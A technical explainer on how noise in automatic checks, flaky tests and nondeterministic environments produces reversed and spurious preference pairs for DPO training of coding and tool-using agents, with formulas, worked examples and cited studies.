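# Noise in automatically generated preference pairs: nondeterministic environments and near-ties

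## How preference pairs are made automatically and when a label is wrong

A preference pair is a training example for a language model, made up of two responses to the same context, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train the language model. They can also train the language model on the pairs directly, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO).

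The labels originally came from people who read two answers and picked the better one. When a program can check the result of a task, such as repairing code or changing a booking in a database, developers can generate the labels automatically. The model attempts the task more than once, an automatic check gives each attempt an outcome score (a number, or pass or fail), and the attempt with the better score is labeled "chosen". This method is inexpensive and scales well, but each label depends on what happened in two runs. A test may fail for reasons unrelated to the code, or a web service may respond during one attempt and time out during the other, and the resulting pair looks the same as one with a reliable label.

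The simplest form of the method needs only programming tasks with tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds each DPO pair from one program that passes and one that fails on the same task. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. The agent receives a bug report and a code repository, and a run whose final code passes the unit tests is preferred to one whose final code fails them. But two whole runs can differ in dozens of turns, and the label doesn't show which of them mattered. Some newer pipelines therefore compare single decisions taken from the same point in the same run.

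### One pipeline from task to pair

In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind for a tool-using model with 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, to imitate 30,395 recorded runs that had passed their checks. The preference pairs come from this fine-tuned model.

The tasks for these pairs take place in synthetic applications with their own records, tools and rules. In a typical task, the agent must read a note about a call with a vendor, confirm who owns an existing reminder, change its text and time, and report the user's notification setting. Each task has executable conditions on the run and on the final state of the records. A run scores 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. If the records already satisfy a target before the agent acts, the pipeline regenerates or revises that target so that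 doing nothing cannot count as success.

In *Davinci-Tool*, collection starts with one complete run, the trunk. The model produces it by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Immediately before each decision, the software saves the state of the environment, the conversation so far, and the list of available tools. It keeps at most ten of these points per trunk as forks, where it can restore the saved state and continue in more than one way. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, similarly relies on a copy of the filesystem saved after every turn.

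Each fork has three candidate decisions. One is already in the trunk, and the model samples the other two with some randomness (at temperature 1.0). For each new candidate, the software restores the saved state, carries out the decision, and lets the model continue greedily to the end. Each candidate therefore has one continuation, or branch, and one outcome score. Since all forks share the trunk, a task needs at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs.

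A fork yields a pair only if at least one of its three candidates succeeds and at least one fails, and it yields at most one pair. Yuan and colleagues obtained 1,150 pairs this way. Only the two turns that differ are used in DPO training, and the rest of each branch is used only to decide the label. These turns average about 70 tokens each and follow a shared context of about 3,340 tokens.

| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After DPO |
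|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service in retail and telecom) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn (sequences of function calls) | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas (varied tool servers, 89 tasks) | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and DPO adds 2 to 3.5 points on each benchmark, though unevenly. Within τ²-bench, the retail score rose by 6.1 points while the telecom score stayed at 96.5. In one BFCL category, where a needed function is missing, the score fell by 1.5 points. On MCP-Atlas the gain is three tasks out of 89, and the results have no error bars. It is reasonable to conclude that the pairs helped, but we can't tell from the scores how many of the 1,150 labels were correct, because a model can improve by training on pairs even if some are mislabeled.

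Every continuation is greedy, so random sampling after the fork cannot cause a difference between two candidates' scores. Anything unpredictable in the tools or the check can still affect a score, and because each candidate gets only one continuation, there is no second score to compare it with. The shared trunk's single score is also used as the outcome of the trunk's own decision at every fork, so one accidental failure there could affect as many as ten pairs.

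### From a pair to a change in the model

Both reward models and DPO start from an assumption about how labels arise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ in context $x$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

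The reward $r(x,y)$ is an unobserved number for how good response $y$ is in context $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, and 3 gives 0.95. The model thus allows for some labels that go against the better response, as long as they become rarer as the difference grows. Errors from a test machine that stalls at random don't meet this condition, because the machine can fail an excellent solution as easily as a mediocre one.

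To train a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, one makes the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. That means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

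DPO reaches the language model without this intermediate step. Suppose that the aim is to maximise reward while staying close to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The best model for that aim, $\pi$, gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. Solving for the reward gives

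$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the context, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another in the same context. What remains is a quantity that one can read off the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the number of times as probable as under the reference that training has made response $y$. Then

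$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

The quantity $m_\theta$ is the implicit margin, the difference in reward that the model itself assigns to the chosen and the rejected response. For one pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

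$$\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ makes the push stronger the more the model disagrees with the label.

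For a single pair with $\beta = 1$, the model starts out equal to its reference, so the implicit margin is 0, the loss is 0.69 and the factor is 0.5. After some training, the chosen response might be 1.65 times as probable as under the reference and the rejected one 0.61 times as probable. The margin is then 1, the loss is 0.31 and the factor is 0.27. If the same two responses then appear with their labels swapped, the margin for that pair is −1 and the factor is 0.73, so the step pushes the better response down about 2.7 times as hard as the correctly labelled pair pushes it up. Dropping the factor doesn't solve this, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it.

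When the pair consists of whole runs, chance in the environment creates a further difficulty. Yu and colleagues derive their loss for multi-turn agents on the assumption that the environment is deterministic, so that the same command in the same state always returns the same output. Their proof shows what the assumption removes. In an environment that behaves unpredictably, the total reward of a run of $H$ turns would include the extra term

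$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big[ V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{h+1}(s')\big] \Big]$$

where $V^*_{h+1}(s)$ is roughly the reward that the agent can still expect from state $s$ after turn $h$, $s_{h+1}$ is the state that actually followed that turn, and $s'$ ranges over the states that could have followed. This is a measure of luck: it is positive when the environment happened to respond better than it does on average. The loss has no place for it, so if the environment is in fact unpredictable, training credits the agent's actions with good luck and blames them for bad.

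### True preferences, reversed pairs and spurious pairs

Consider a coding agent that has to repair a program which sometimes crashes because it opens a file before the download of that file has finished. Fix A makes the program wait for a signal that the download is complete. Fix B makes it pause for half a second, which is usually enough, though not when the machine is busy. Say that fix A passes the test suite in 98 runs out of 100, the other two being stalls of the test machine, and that fix B passes in 80. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

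Fix A is better, and one can state this without reference to any single run. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the outcome scores of the two fixes in one run each, the true preference between them is the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}[S_A] - \mathbb{E}[S_B]$$

with the expectation taken over everything that can vary by chance. For pass/fail scores it is the difference between two pass rates, here 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 in favour of fix A. With finished fixes the chance lies in the environment and in the check. With a decision in the middle of a run it also lies in what the model does next, and that part can be large. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, had search agents answer questions that require several lookups, cut each run off just before its final answer, and sampled 32 new continuations from that point. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 32 was 10% to 25% higher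 than the share that a single continuation got right. More attempts are bound to help somewhat, but a gain of that size means that many of the saved states led sometimes to success and sometimes to failure. A single greedy continuation, as in *Davinci-Tool*, follows only one of those paths.

If a pipeline tests each fix once, both will usually pass and it will form no pair. Sometimes fix B fails and fix A passes, and the label is right. But if the machine stalls while testing fix A and then runs quickly enough for fix B to pass, fix B becomes the chosen response. This is called a reversed pair because its label contradicts the true preference. Training on it with DPO makes the agent more inclined to write fixed pauses like the one in fix B.

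A different error arises if both fixes wait for the signal and differ only in their variable names. Their pass rates are equal, so there is no true preference between them and they should not form a pair. But if a stall makes one fix fail its test while the other passes, the rule for accepting pairs is satisfied. The label of this spurious pair is determined by chance, and it trains the model towards whatever distinguishes the two texts, in this case a variable name.

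### Noise and bias

All of these mistakes come from noise, which is a different problem from bias. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement. Systematic error, or bias, is by the definition of JCGM the part that stays constant or varies in a predictable way. Applied to outcome scores, the score of run $i$ is

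$$S_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the quality that the developer cares about, $b$ is the bias of the set-up, and $e_i$ is noise with an average of zero. If the runs are independent and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the noise left in the average of $n$ runs has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred runs reduce it to a tenth, while $b$ remains exactly as it was. The same holds well outside computing: according to the US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide to errors in dietary surveys, repeat measures cannot reduce or eliminate systematic error.

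A language model judge that prefers long answers has this kind of bias, and so does a test suite that runs only on fast, idle machines, where fix B's half-second pause is always long enough. Even after a thousand runs on those machines, the two fixes would look equally good. Because the true preference compares expected outcome scores, bias changes the true preference itself, so a label can match it and still be wrong about which program a user would want. The remedy is a better check, such as a test under load.

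Repeating a run reduces noise only to the extent that the repetitions are independent. If fix A failed because the machine was overloaded, ten more attempts on that machine in the same minute may well all fail too, and their average will be no closer to 0.98 than the first result was.

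## How chance differences between runs become wrong pairs

Suppose that a pipeline runs each of two candidates once, scores each run as pass or fail, and forms a pair only if the scores differ. Candidate A passes with probability $p_A$ and candidate B with a lower probability $p_B$, so the true preference is for A. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the other. With probability $p_A(1-p_B)$, A passes and B fails, and the label is right. With probability $p_B(1-p_A)$, B passes and A fails, and the pair is reversed. The flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that the label of a pair is the reverse of the correct one, is therefore

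$$\varepsilon = \frac{p_B(1-p_A)}{p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)}$$

For a few invented pass rates, the formula gives these results:

| Pass rate of A | Pass rate of B | Chance that a pair forms | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 21% | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 12% | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 14% | 32% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% |

The two repairs of the download bug have pass rates of 0.98 and 0.80, so the program with the fixed pause would win about one pair in 13. The flip rate depends on the ratio of the odds of passing, so two comparisons with the same gap in pass rates can have different flip rates. The gap is 0.10 both for 0.99 against 0.89 and for 0.60 against 0.50, yet the flip rate is five times as high in the second comparison. A pass rate of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, about 12 times the odds at 0.89, whereas the odds at 0.60 are only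 1.5 times those at 0.50.

Written with logarithms of these odds, the chance of a correct label is

$$1-\varepsilon = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-odds of passing as the reward. Pass/fail labels from independent runs therefore fit the assumption behind reward models and DPO, but the reward they fit is the log-odds of passing the check, including the effect of random stalls, rather than the quality of the program. On a machine that stalls in 2% of runs, even a perfect program has odds of only 49 to 1 of passing.

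Real candidates can be much closer together than most of those in the table. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated 100 "skills", written instructions that an agent receives along with its task. They ran the agent 8 to 15 times with each skill on each of 11 command-line tasks. They used the first run to choose the better of two skills and the remaining runs to estimate which was better. The choice based on a single run matched that estimate 49.7% of the time, give or take 1.9 points, which is no better than a coin toss.

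The skills in such pools differ only slightly. In a second pool of 100, the best skill for each task scored 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than luck alone would produce among equally good skills. At pass rates near one half, a gap of 3.4 points gives a flip rate of about 47%. The 49.7% doesn't strictly measure the flip rate, since a selector may also have to choose when both runs pass or both fail. The estimates of which skill was better also rest on at most 14 runs per task, and mistakes in them pull the measured accuracy towards 50%. Still, the result is a reason not to trust one run per candidate when the candidates are variations on the same idea.

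### Why discarding ties concentrates the noise

Many candidates that a pipeline compares don't differ at all, and a check that is right nearly every time can still produce a large share of meaningless labels from them. Take 1,000 candidate pairs from a capable agent. In 800 of them both results are correct, and in the other 200 one is correct and one is incorrect. The check fails 3% of correct results falsely, independently of each other, and never passes an incorrect one. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not measured rates of test failure.)

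Two correct results form a pair when exactly one of them fails, which happens with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. The 800 equal pairs therefore produce about 47 spurious preference pairs. The pipeline keeps 194 of the 200 real contrasts and loses the other 6 because the correct result fails too. In total it keeps 241 pairs, of which 19% are spurious.

The increase from 3% to 19% comes from the rule that drops ties. When the check works on two correct results, both pass and the pipeline throws the comparison away. When it misfires on one of them, the pipeline keeps the comparison as training data. If $f$ is the false-failure rate, $e$ the share of candidate pairs in which both results are correct, and $d$ the share with one correct and one incorrect result, then the spurious share is

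$$\frac{2fe}{2fe + d}$$

The share of meaningless labels grows as the agent improves. If 95% of the candidate pairs are both correct and only 5% contain a real contrast, the same 3% error rate makes 53% of the labels meaningless. Easy tasks are therefore a poor source of pairs, because they yield few pairs and many of those come from errors.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested the same arithmetic on larger groups while training a tool-using model with 2 billion parameters. The model attempted each task eight times, and the software deliberately turned 10% of correct results into failures. Among $G$ correct attempts with independent false failures at rate $f$, the chance that at least one passes and at least one fails is

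$$1 - (1-f)^G - f^G$$

For two attempts this reduces to $2f(1-f)$, the expression used above. For eight attempts at 10% it gives 57.0%, close to the 55.8% that Sakib observed (2,080 of 3,726 groups had such a split). A random number generator produced the errors, so the match confirms the formula but is not evidence of how often real checks misfire.

*Davinci-Tool* uses three candidates per fork. With a false-failure rate of 3%, 8.7% of the forks where every branch succeeds would produce a spurious pair, compared with 5.8% if there were two candidates. Picking the best and worst of many continuous scores can similarly turn chance differences into spurious pairs.

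These calculations depend heavily on faults being independent between attempts. In a second version of the experiment, all eight attempts at a task shared one random draw for the grader, so either every correct result kept its grade or every one lost it. None of the 3,989 groups of correct attempts showed a difference in grades. When a fault affects both branches in the same way, the pipeline loses a pair but doesn't create a false one.

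The same selection effect appears when a system repeatedly keeps the higher-scoring candidate. Zeng and colleagues followed 16 runs of two methods that revise an agent's instructions in this way. The instructions improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores that the methods used for selection. When the researchers re-evaluated the same instructions with eight runs per task, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

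### Why false failures alone do not reverse a pair

The example with 1,000 candidate pairs produced 47 spurious pairs and no reversed ones. This holds for any rate of false failures, as long as the candidates are finished results that are plainly correct or incorrect. Let $f$ again be the chance that a correct result fails and $g$ the chance that an incorrect result passes. If the errors are independent and the rates are the same for all candidates, one comparison has these possible outcomes:

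| The two results | Correct label | Reversed pair | Spurious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one incorrect | $(1-f)(1-g)$ | $fg$ | none |
| Both correct | none | none | $2f(1-f)$ |
| Both incorrect | none | none | $2g(1-g)$ |

In the remaining cases the scores are equal and no pair forms. A reversed pair has probability $fg$ because the correct result has to fail and the incorrect one has to pass. If $g$ is zero, an incorrect result never passes, so it can't become the chosen response. False failures then delete real pairs by making both results fail, and create spurious pairs when only one of two correct results fails.

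These reversals are rare at moderate error rates, even when both kinds of error occur. If $f$ and $g$ are both 3%, about 0.1% of the pairs made from one correct and one incorrect result are reversed. If the check instead passes 20% of incorrect results, this rises to only 0.8%.

The exceptions come from programs with intermittent faults. In the download example, the half-second pause is a flawed repair that passes in 80 runs out of 100, so its false-pass rate is 0.8. The pair is reversed when this repair passes and a stall occurs during the test of the sound repair. The stall has a probability of 0.02, so reversed pairs make up 1.6% of all comparisons, or 7.5% of the pairs that form.

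If the tests are biased and never exercise a bug, a pair that forms because the correct program stalled is spurious by definition, although a user would call it reversed. Unequal error rates are also a bias. If one of two correct programs is slow and often hits the time limit, its expected score is lower, which creates a true preference for the faster program whether or not the developer cares about speed.

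Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both error rates into one number, $J = 1 - f - g$, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that works no better than chance. If a candidate leads to a correct result with probability $c$, its pass rate is

$$p = c(1-f) + (1-c)g = g + Jc$$

The gap between two candidates' pass rates is then $J(c_A - c_B)$. As long as $J$ is positive, the check's errors shrink this gap but don't change its sign. The better candidate still has the higher expected score, and the errors only make individual comparisons less reliable.

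### Chance in what the agent does next

For a decision in the middle of a run, $c$ usually lies between 0 and 1, so pairs can be reversed even when the check makes no errors. If decision A leads to a correct result in 60% of continuations and decision B in 50%, then with one sampled continuation each and a perfect check, 40% of the pairs are reversed. If the check instead wrongly fails 3% of correct results, the share rises only to 40.3%. In this invented case, making the tests more reliable would hardly improve the labels.

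Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on comparisons of this kind in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. Their method forks a run at a few turns and follows one alternative action from each fork to the end. The difference between the two pass/fail outcomes becomes the training signal for the original action. The method uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the comparison is the same as for a preference pair. Li and colleagues note that a deterministic environment does not remove the randomness in the agent's later choices.

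In one of their examples, the agent had to fix a numerical precision problem. It opened the test file on its third turn, found the tolerance that the tests expected, and succeeded. In the alternative branch it opened the documentation instead, never identified the right tolerance, and failed. Training therefore credited the decision to open the test file. That may well be right, but in a second continuation of the alternative branch, the agent might have opened the test file just one turn later, after reading the documentation. Li and colleagues caution that one pair of continuations doesn't establish what an individual action contributed.

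Yuan and colleagues avoid this randomness by decoding their branches greedily. But if the greedy path after a good decision runs into a problem that nine out of ten sampled continuations would avoid, the label is wrong for a model that developers will use with sampling. Rerunning the greedy continuation is likely to repeat the mistake, so greedy decoding can turn a random error into a stable one that reruns don't reveal.

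Greedy runs aren't perfectly repeatable either. Li and colleagues evaluated two untrained agents three times each on the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, using greedy decoding. The agents solved 22.6% and 23.4% on average, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The researchers attribute this variation to the sandbox and to the computation of the model's outputs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated queries produced different programs even under greedy decoding.

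### Which part of the variation a rerun samples again

According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), chance enters an agent's run through the model's sampling and faulty plugins, through delays, rate limits and unstable responses in the environment, and through retries and timeouts in the surrounding software. One can estimate how much each contributes with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity into the variance between group averages and the average variance within groups. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this law to separate differences between test questions from chance in a model's answers.

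Sakib applies the law to repeated runs of one task, with one part for the environment and one for everything else, and counts grading errors as part of the environment. For preference pairs it helps to give the check a term of its own. Let $S$ be the outcome score of a branch, $W$ the chance events in the environment, and $L$ the random draws by which the agent makes its later choices. If $W$ and $L$ are independent,

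$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid W]\big)}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}_L(\mathbb{E}[S \mid W, L] \mid W)\big]}_{\text{later choices}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid W, L)\big]}_{\text{check}}$$

The term for later choices also contains their interaction with the environment, such as an outage that only some continuations manage to work around.

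In an invented example, an outage affects one run in ten. A decision leads to a correct result in 70% of continuations without an outage and in 10% with one, and the check wrongly fails 3% of correct results. The pass rate is 0.62 and the variance of a single score is 0.235. The environment contributes 13% of this variance, the agent's later choices 79%, and the check 8%.

The proportions can be very different in practice. Sakib ran the 2-billion-parameter agent on 16 tasks, with simulated faults at a rate of 25% per tool call. Each task had eight fault schedules, with eight runs under each. The environment accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in outcomes before training and 44% to 53% after it. These values aren't typical, because he chose the mix of faults to give the environment an appreciable share. A label depends on the difference between two scores, and if both branches are run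 under the same faults, the environment's term drops out of the variance of that difference.

A rerun can reduce only the variation that it samples again:

| What the pipeline repeats | Later choices | Environment | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check, on the saved final result | fixed | fixed | sampled again |
| The recorded actions, in a live environment | fixed | sampled again | sampled again |
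| A sampled continuation, with recorded tool responses | sampled again | fixed | sampled again |
| A sampled continuation, in a live environment | sampled again | sampled again | sampled again |

In the hypothetical outage example, averaging ten runs of the check on the same final result would leave 93% of the variance. Averaging ten independent continuations in a live environment would leave 10%, but it would require running ten full branches.

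*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports how much the share of tasks solved varies when everything is rerun and when only the language model judge is rerun. Over three complete repetitions, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored the same runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. A complete repetition includes a new judgement, so for the same set-up its results should vary at least as much as those from rerunning the judge alone. For Kimi 2.6 they appear to vary less, which suggests that three repetitions are too few to separate noise in the judge from noise in the runs.

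These figures are averages over a whole benchmark, in which changes on individual tasks largely cancel out, so their small size is also weak evidence about single labels. Even if each of 300 tasks were decided by a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the average would be only 2.9 points.

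## Flaky tests and unstable test infrastructure

The earlier examples assumed a round 3% rate of false failures, but the actual rate depends on a pipeline's tests and the machines that run them. A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. Software engineers studied flaky tests long before developers trained agents on test results, and most of the evidence on false failures comes from their work.

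### Why unchanged code passes and then fails

Many tests depend on more than the code they check, so their results can change even when the code does not. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 open-source projects 400 times, 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random order.

Test order was the most common cause, behind 59% of the flaky tests in the study. Suppose one test changes a shared setting and doesn't change it back. A later test that relies on the default then fails, although it passes on its own. A test can also pass only because an earlier one opened the database connection it needs. A fixed order hides both problems until someone adds or removes a test, which a coding agent may do as part of its repair.

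Tests can also be flaky because they depend on the order of items within a program. Python orders the elements of a set by their hash values, which are numbers computed from the elements. Since version 3.3, it has by default used a new random seed for these hashes each time a program starts, so a test that expects "a, b" may get "b, a" on the next run. File listings can cause the same problem. One test in the Python sample expected two file names in alphabetical order, which the underlying function doesn't guarantee.

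Other tests depend on random numbers or on the clock. A test for a card-game library shuffled a deck and required the top card to change, but occasionally the same card stays on top. A test for a job scheduler created a job that runs every five minutes and checked that the next run was at least a second away. If the test starts at a random moment, it fails about once in 300 runs. A test that converts a timestamp to a date without specifying a time zone may also get a different date on a server set to a different time zone.

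Timing in concurrent programs varies from run to run, which can change a test's result. One test gave a background task 0.01 seconds to respond, which is enough on an idle machine but not always on a busy one. Tests that use the network also depend on somebody else's machine. A test for a geocoding library queried a live online service and failed when the answer took more than ten seconds.

Gruber and colleagues examined 100 flaky tests by hand, excluding those caused by test order or infrastructure faults. They attributed 42 to the network and 37 to randomness. The main causes differ between programming languages. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) summarises earlier studies in which concurrency (several activities running at once) was the main cause in JavaScript projects and Android applications.

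Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, asked three language models to identify flaky tests from the test code alone. The best combination of model and prompt did only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers also examined 50 flaky tests themselves and found that a test's code often doesn't contain the cause, which may lie in a helper function defined elsewhere. A pipeline therefore has to run the tests to find out which are flaky.

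### How often it happens

Gruber and colleagues found that 0.86% of 876,186 Python tests were flaky. The flaky tests came from 4.5% of the projects, with an average of 7.5 per affected project, so much of a pipeline's noise will likely come from a minority of repositories. Berndt and colleagues used FlakeBench, a collection of Java tests in which 280 of 8,574 (3.3%) gave mixed results in 100 runs.

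These figures count tests that ever changed their result, whereas a false-failure rate is per run. A task usually requires every test in a set to pass, so the chance of a false failure grows with the number of tests. If each of 50 tests independently fails a correct program once in 1,000 runs, the set fails it 4.9% of the time.

A single check beforehand doesn't catch all flaky tests. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) describes 2,162 program versions whose tests ran 30 times each during energy measurements. Seven versions (0.32%) showed flaky behaviour, and some had passed an initial build check. One of them failed in 5 of its 30 runs. If a pipeline used that version as a task, two equally correct solutions would form a spurious pair about 28% of the time.

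### Three reruns of the reference fix

Recent training sets have higher rates of flaky tests. Li and colleagues filtered their tasks before training. They ran each candidate task's reference fix (the project developers' own repair) three times in separate sandboxes, with a different random seed and a shuffled test order each time. They kept a task only if the tests gave the same result in all three runs.

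This filter discarded 6.8% of the candidates (166 tasks) from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench. Both are collections of programming tasks from real repositories. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on set order, hash seeds or time zones. The shuffling also destabilizes tests that would be stable in a fixed order, so some of the discarded tasks might have been usable.

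The filter misses many tests that fail only occasionally. If the reference fix fails with probability $q$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the task survives with probability

$$(1-q)^3 + q^3$$

because the three results agree if all pass or all fail. For $q$ = 5% this is 0.86, and for $q$ = 20% it is 0.52. The discard rate alone therefore doesn't reveal how many flaky tasks remain. The following table assumes, for simplicity, that all flaky tasks in the pool have the same failure rate, and shows what a discard rate of 6.8% would then imply:

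| Failure rate of a flaky task | Chance of surviving the filter | Flaky share before filtering | Flaky share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 9% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.52 | 14% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 48% | 44% |

The same discard rate could come from a pool in which 9% of tasks are flaky or, in an extreme case, one in which nearly half are. More reruns narrow this range slowly. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it takes about 170 runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, flakiness not caused by test order. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cautions that even 10,000 executions may miss some rare cases, and that different ways of rerunning tests expose different but overlapping sets of flaky tests.

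A more basic limitation is that the filter runs only the reference fix. An agent's patch may introduce its own fault, such as the half-second pause in the download example or a result that depends on set order. The tests can then give mixed results for that patch even though they are stable for the reference fix, and rerunning the reference fix more times would not reveal this. These failures are real because the patch is unreliable, so discarding the task would remove a useful comparison.

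Li and colleagues acknowledge that some variation remains, mainly in tests that depend on the order of file listings. They froze or recorded packages and web services to deal with changes in those. They also added noise deliberately by replacing the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs from recorded reruns. The trained agent solved 36.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without added noise, 35.6% with noise in 5% of steps, and 34.8% with noise in 10%. An agent trained without forks solved 33.4%. The method thus kept some of its advantage, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the added noise was roughly symmetric, unlike a fault that always harms the slower branch.

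### Warm-up runs

Chance failures can also corrupt a task when its tests are chosen. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark built at Meta from developers' requests to an AI assistant. Each task needs at least one test that fails before the developer's change and passes after it. If the build system breaks down while running an unrelated test on the old code, and the test then passes on the new code, it appears to meet this condition.

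An early version of the pipeline ran each test only once and let such tests through. They later produced false passes, succeeding even when an agent had changed nothing, which inflated the measured success rates. The typical task in the finished benchmark has only one test of this kind, so one badly chosen test can decide the whole score.

The current pipeline runs each test three times on the old code and uses only the third result. The first two are warm-up runs, because early runs often fail while the system is still setting up the sandbox. The pipeline also drops a test if its final log matches a known pattern of temporary failure, such as a sandbox error or a timeout.

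Warm-up runs address failures that occur at the start, but they don't help with a test that fails at random. If such a test fails 20% of the time, its third run has a 20% chance of failing regardless of the first two. When that run fails, the test enters the benchmark unless its log shows that the failure was random. Requiring all three runs to fail would reduce the chance to 0.8% and still keep every test that always fails on the old code. If a test like this is the only check for a task, two useless patches will form a spurious pair 32% of the time, because one passes and the other fails.

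### Memory, time and load

In the Python study, 28% of the flaky tests gave mixed results because of infrastructure problems, such as a failed package installation or a full disk. All runs on one machine tended to fail for a short period, after which the problem disappeared. If such a period affects both branches, the pipeline only loses a pair. But if the branches run hours apart, one may fail while the other passes, and the pair then gets a label based on a difference in machine or time.

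Milder shortages of computing resources also affect whether tests pass. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of many resource settings. They observed 86 flaky tests with four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory. Across all settings they observed 608, partly because the restricted settings added many more runs. The failure rate of 283 of these 608 tests differed significantly between restricted and unrestricted resources. Processor time mattered most in Java and JavaScript, while memory mattered most in Python, largely because of a single project.

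One Java test shows how much the machine can change the quality of the labels. It starts a small sandbox and runs a line of JavaScript in it. The last column gives the chance that two equally correct programs would form a spurious pair if this test were the only check and its failures were independent:

| Resources | Failures in 300 runs | Chance of a spurious pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 GiB of memory | 2 | 1.3% |
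| 4 cores, 0.5 GiB | 18 | 11% |
| 0.1 core, 16 GiB | 80 | 39% |

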